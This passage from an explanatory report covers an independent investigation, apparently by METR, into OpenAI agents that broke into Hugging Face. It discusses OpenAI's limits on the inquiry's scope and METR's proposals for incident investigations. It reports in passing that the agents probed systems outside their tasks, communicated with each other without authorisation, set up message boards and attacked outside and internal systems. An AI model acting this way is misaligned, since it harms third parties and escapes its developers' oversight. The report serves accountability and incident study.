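OpenAI also looked for the origins of this behaviour in the chains of thought from earlier training. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and OpenAI found cases where training had rewarded this. Serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents also became more common. These findings could explain why the agents turned so readily to the package store.

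Wijk and colleagues could not confirm any of this. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the causes in training, the effectiveness of the safeguards and the planned remedies, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it was published.

### OpenAI's control over the inquiry

OpenAI also set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later, and the investigators saw only one from before 6 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July. The investigation did not cover the agents' first message boards in May or their later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

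OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed the investigators to quote 30 of the more than 100 passages from the raw chains of thought in their private version. They had to paraphrase the rest. OpenAI also commented on drafts, which led to factual corrections and changes in structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators state that, apart from cases the report mentions, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

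METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. Wijk and colleagues write that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their claims, but readers can't tell which passages it affected.

In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a reader praises the investigators but criticises OpenAI for its "extremely restrictive terms for access" and for taking credit for an independent inquiry. The reader asks for investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access the NTSB has after a transport accident, and suggests that the law should require both after serious incidents. The comparison is fair, because the NTSB decided for itself what to publish about Uber's software after the crash in Tempe.

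The investigators describe OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and consider the inquiry an excellent precedent. OpenAI invited them back after their first draft raised doubts about how complete the data was. When a test during the second visit showed that the transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity, OpenAI invited them a third time and supplied a nearly complete set. Without that set, they would have published conclusions based on less than a third of the activity.

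Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI on 25 July to release the details of the attack for others in the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

### METR's proposals for future inquiries

Shortly before this investigation, METR had described what it considers a proper one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal: AI companies would record all incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and independent researchers would lead or closely review the investigations of the worst ones. The table compares the access METR asks for with the access its own staff received a few days later.

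| METR's proposal | In the Hugging Face inquiry |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Sol only |
| Read complete transcripts, or use the original environments | About 1,300 nearly complete transcripts, almost all from one week |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| Assess whether the planned remedies address the causes | Outside the agreed scope |

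METR also suggests that the most thorough inquiries include *ablation tests*, in which a developer removes part of the training data, retrains the model and checks whether the behaviour disappears. This would apply counterfactual replay to training, and would take far more compute than rerunning a decision. In this case, it could test OpenAI's suggestion that agents learned to misuse shared systems because training had rewarded them for it.

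Recording minor incidents could be just as useful as investigating major ones. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that aviation and healthcare have formal systems for reporting near misses as well as accidents. The message board that OpenAI's staff found in June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, would have been worth reporting in such a system. METR had already documented 44 incidents at several companies in a May report.

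METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it suggests that narrower initial inquiries could establish basic facts sooner, as this one did within a month.
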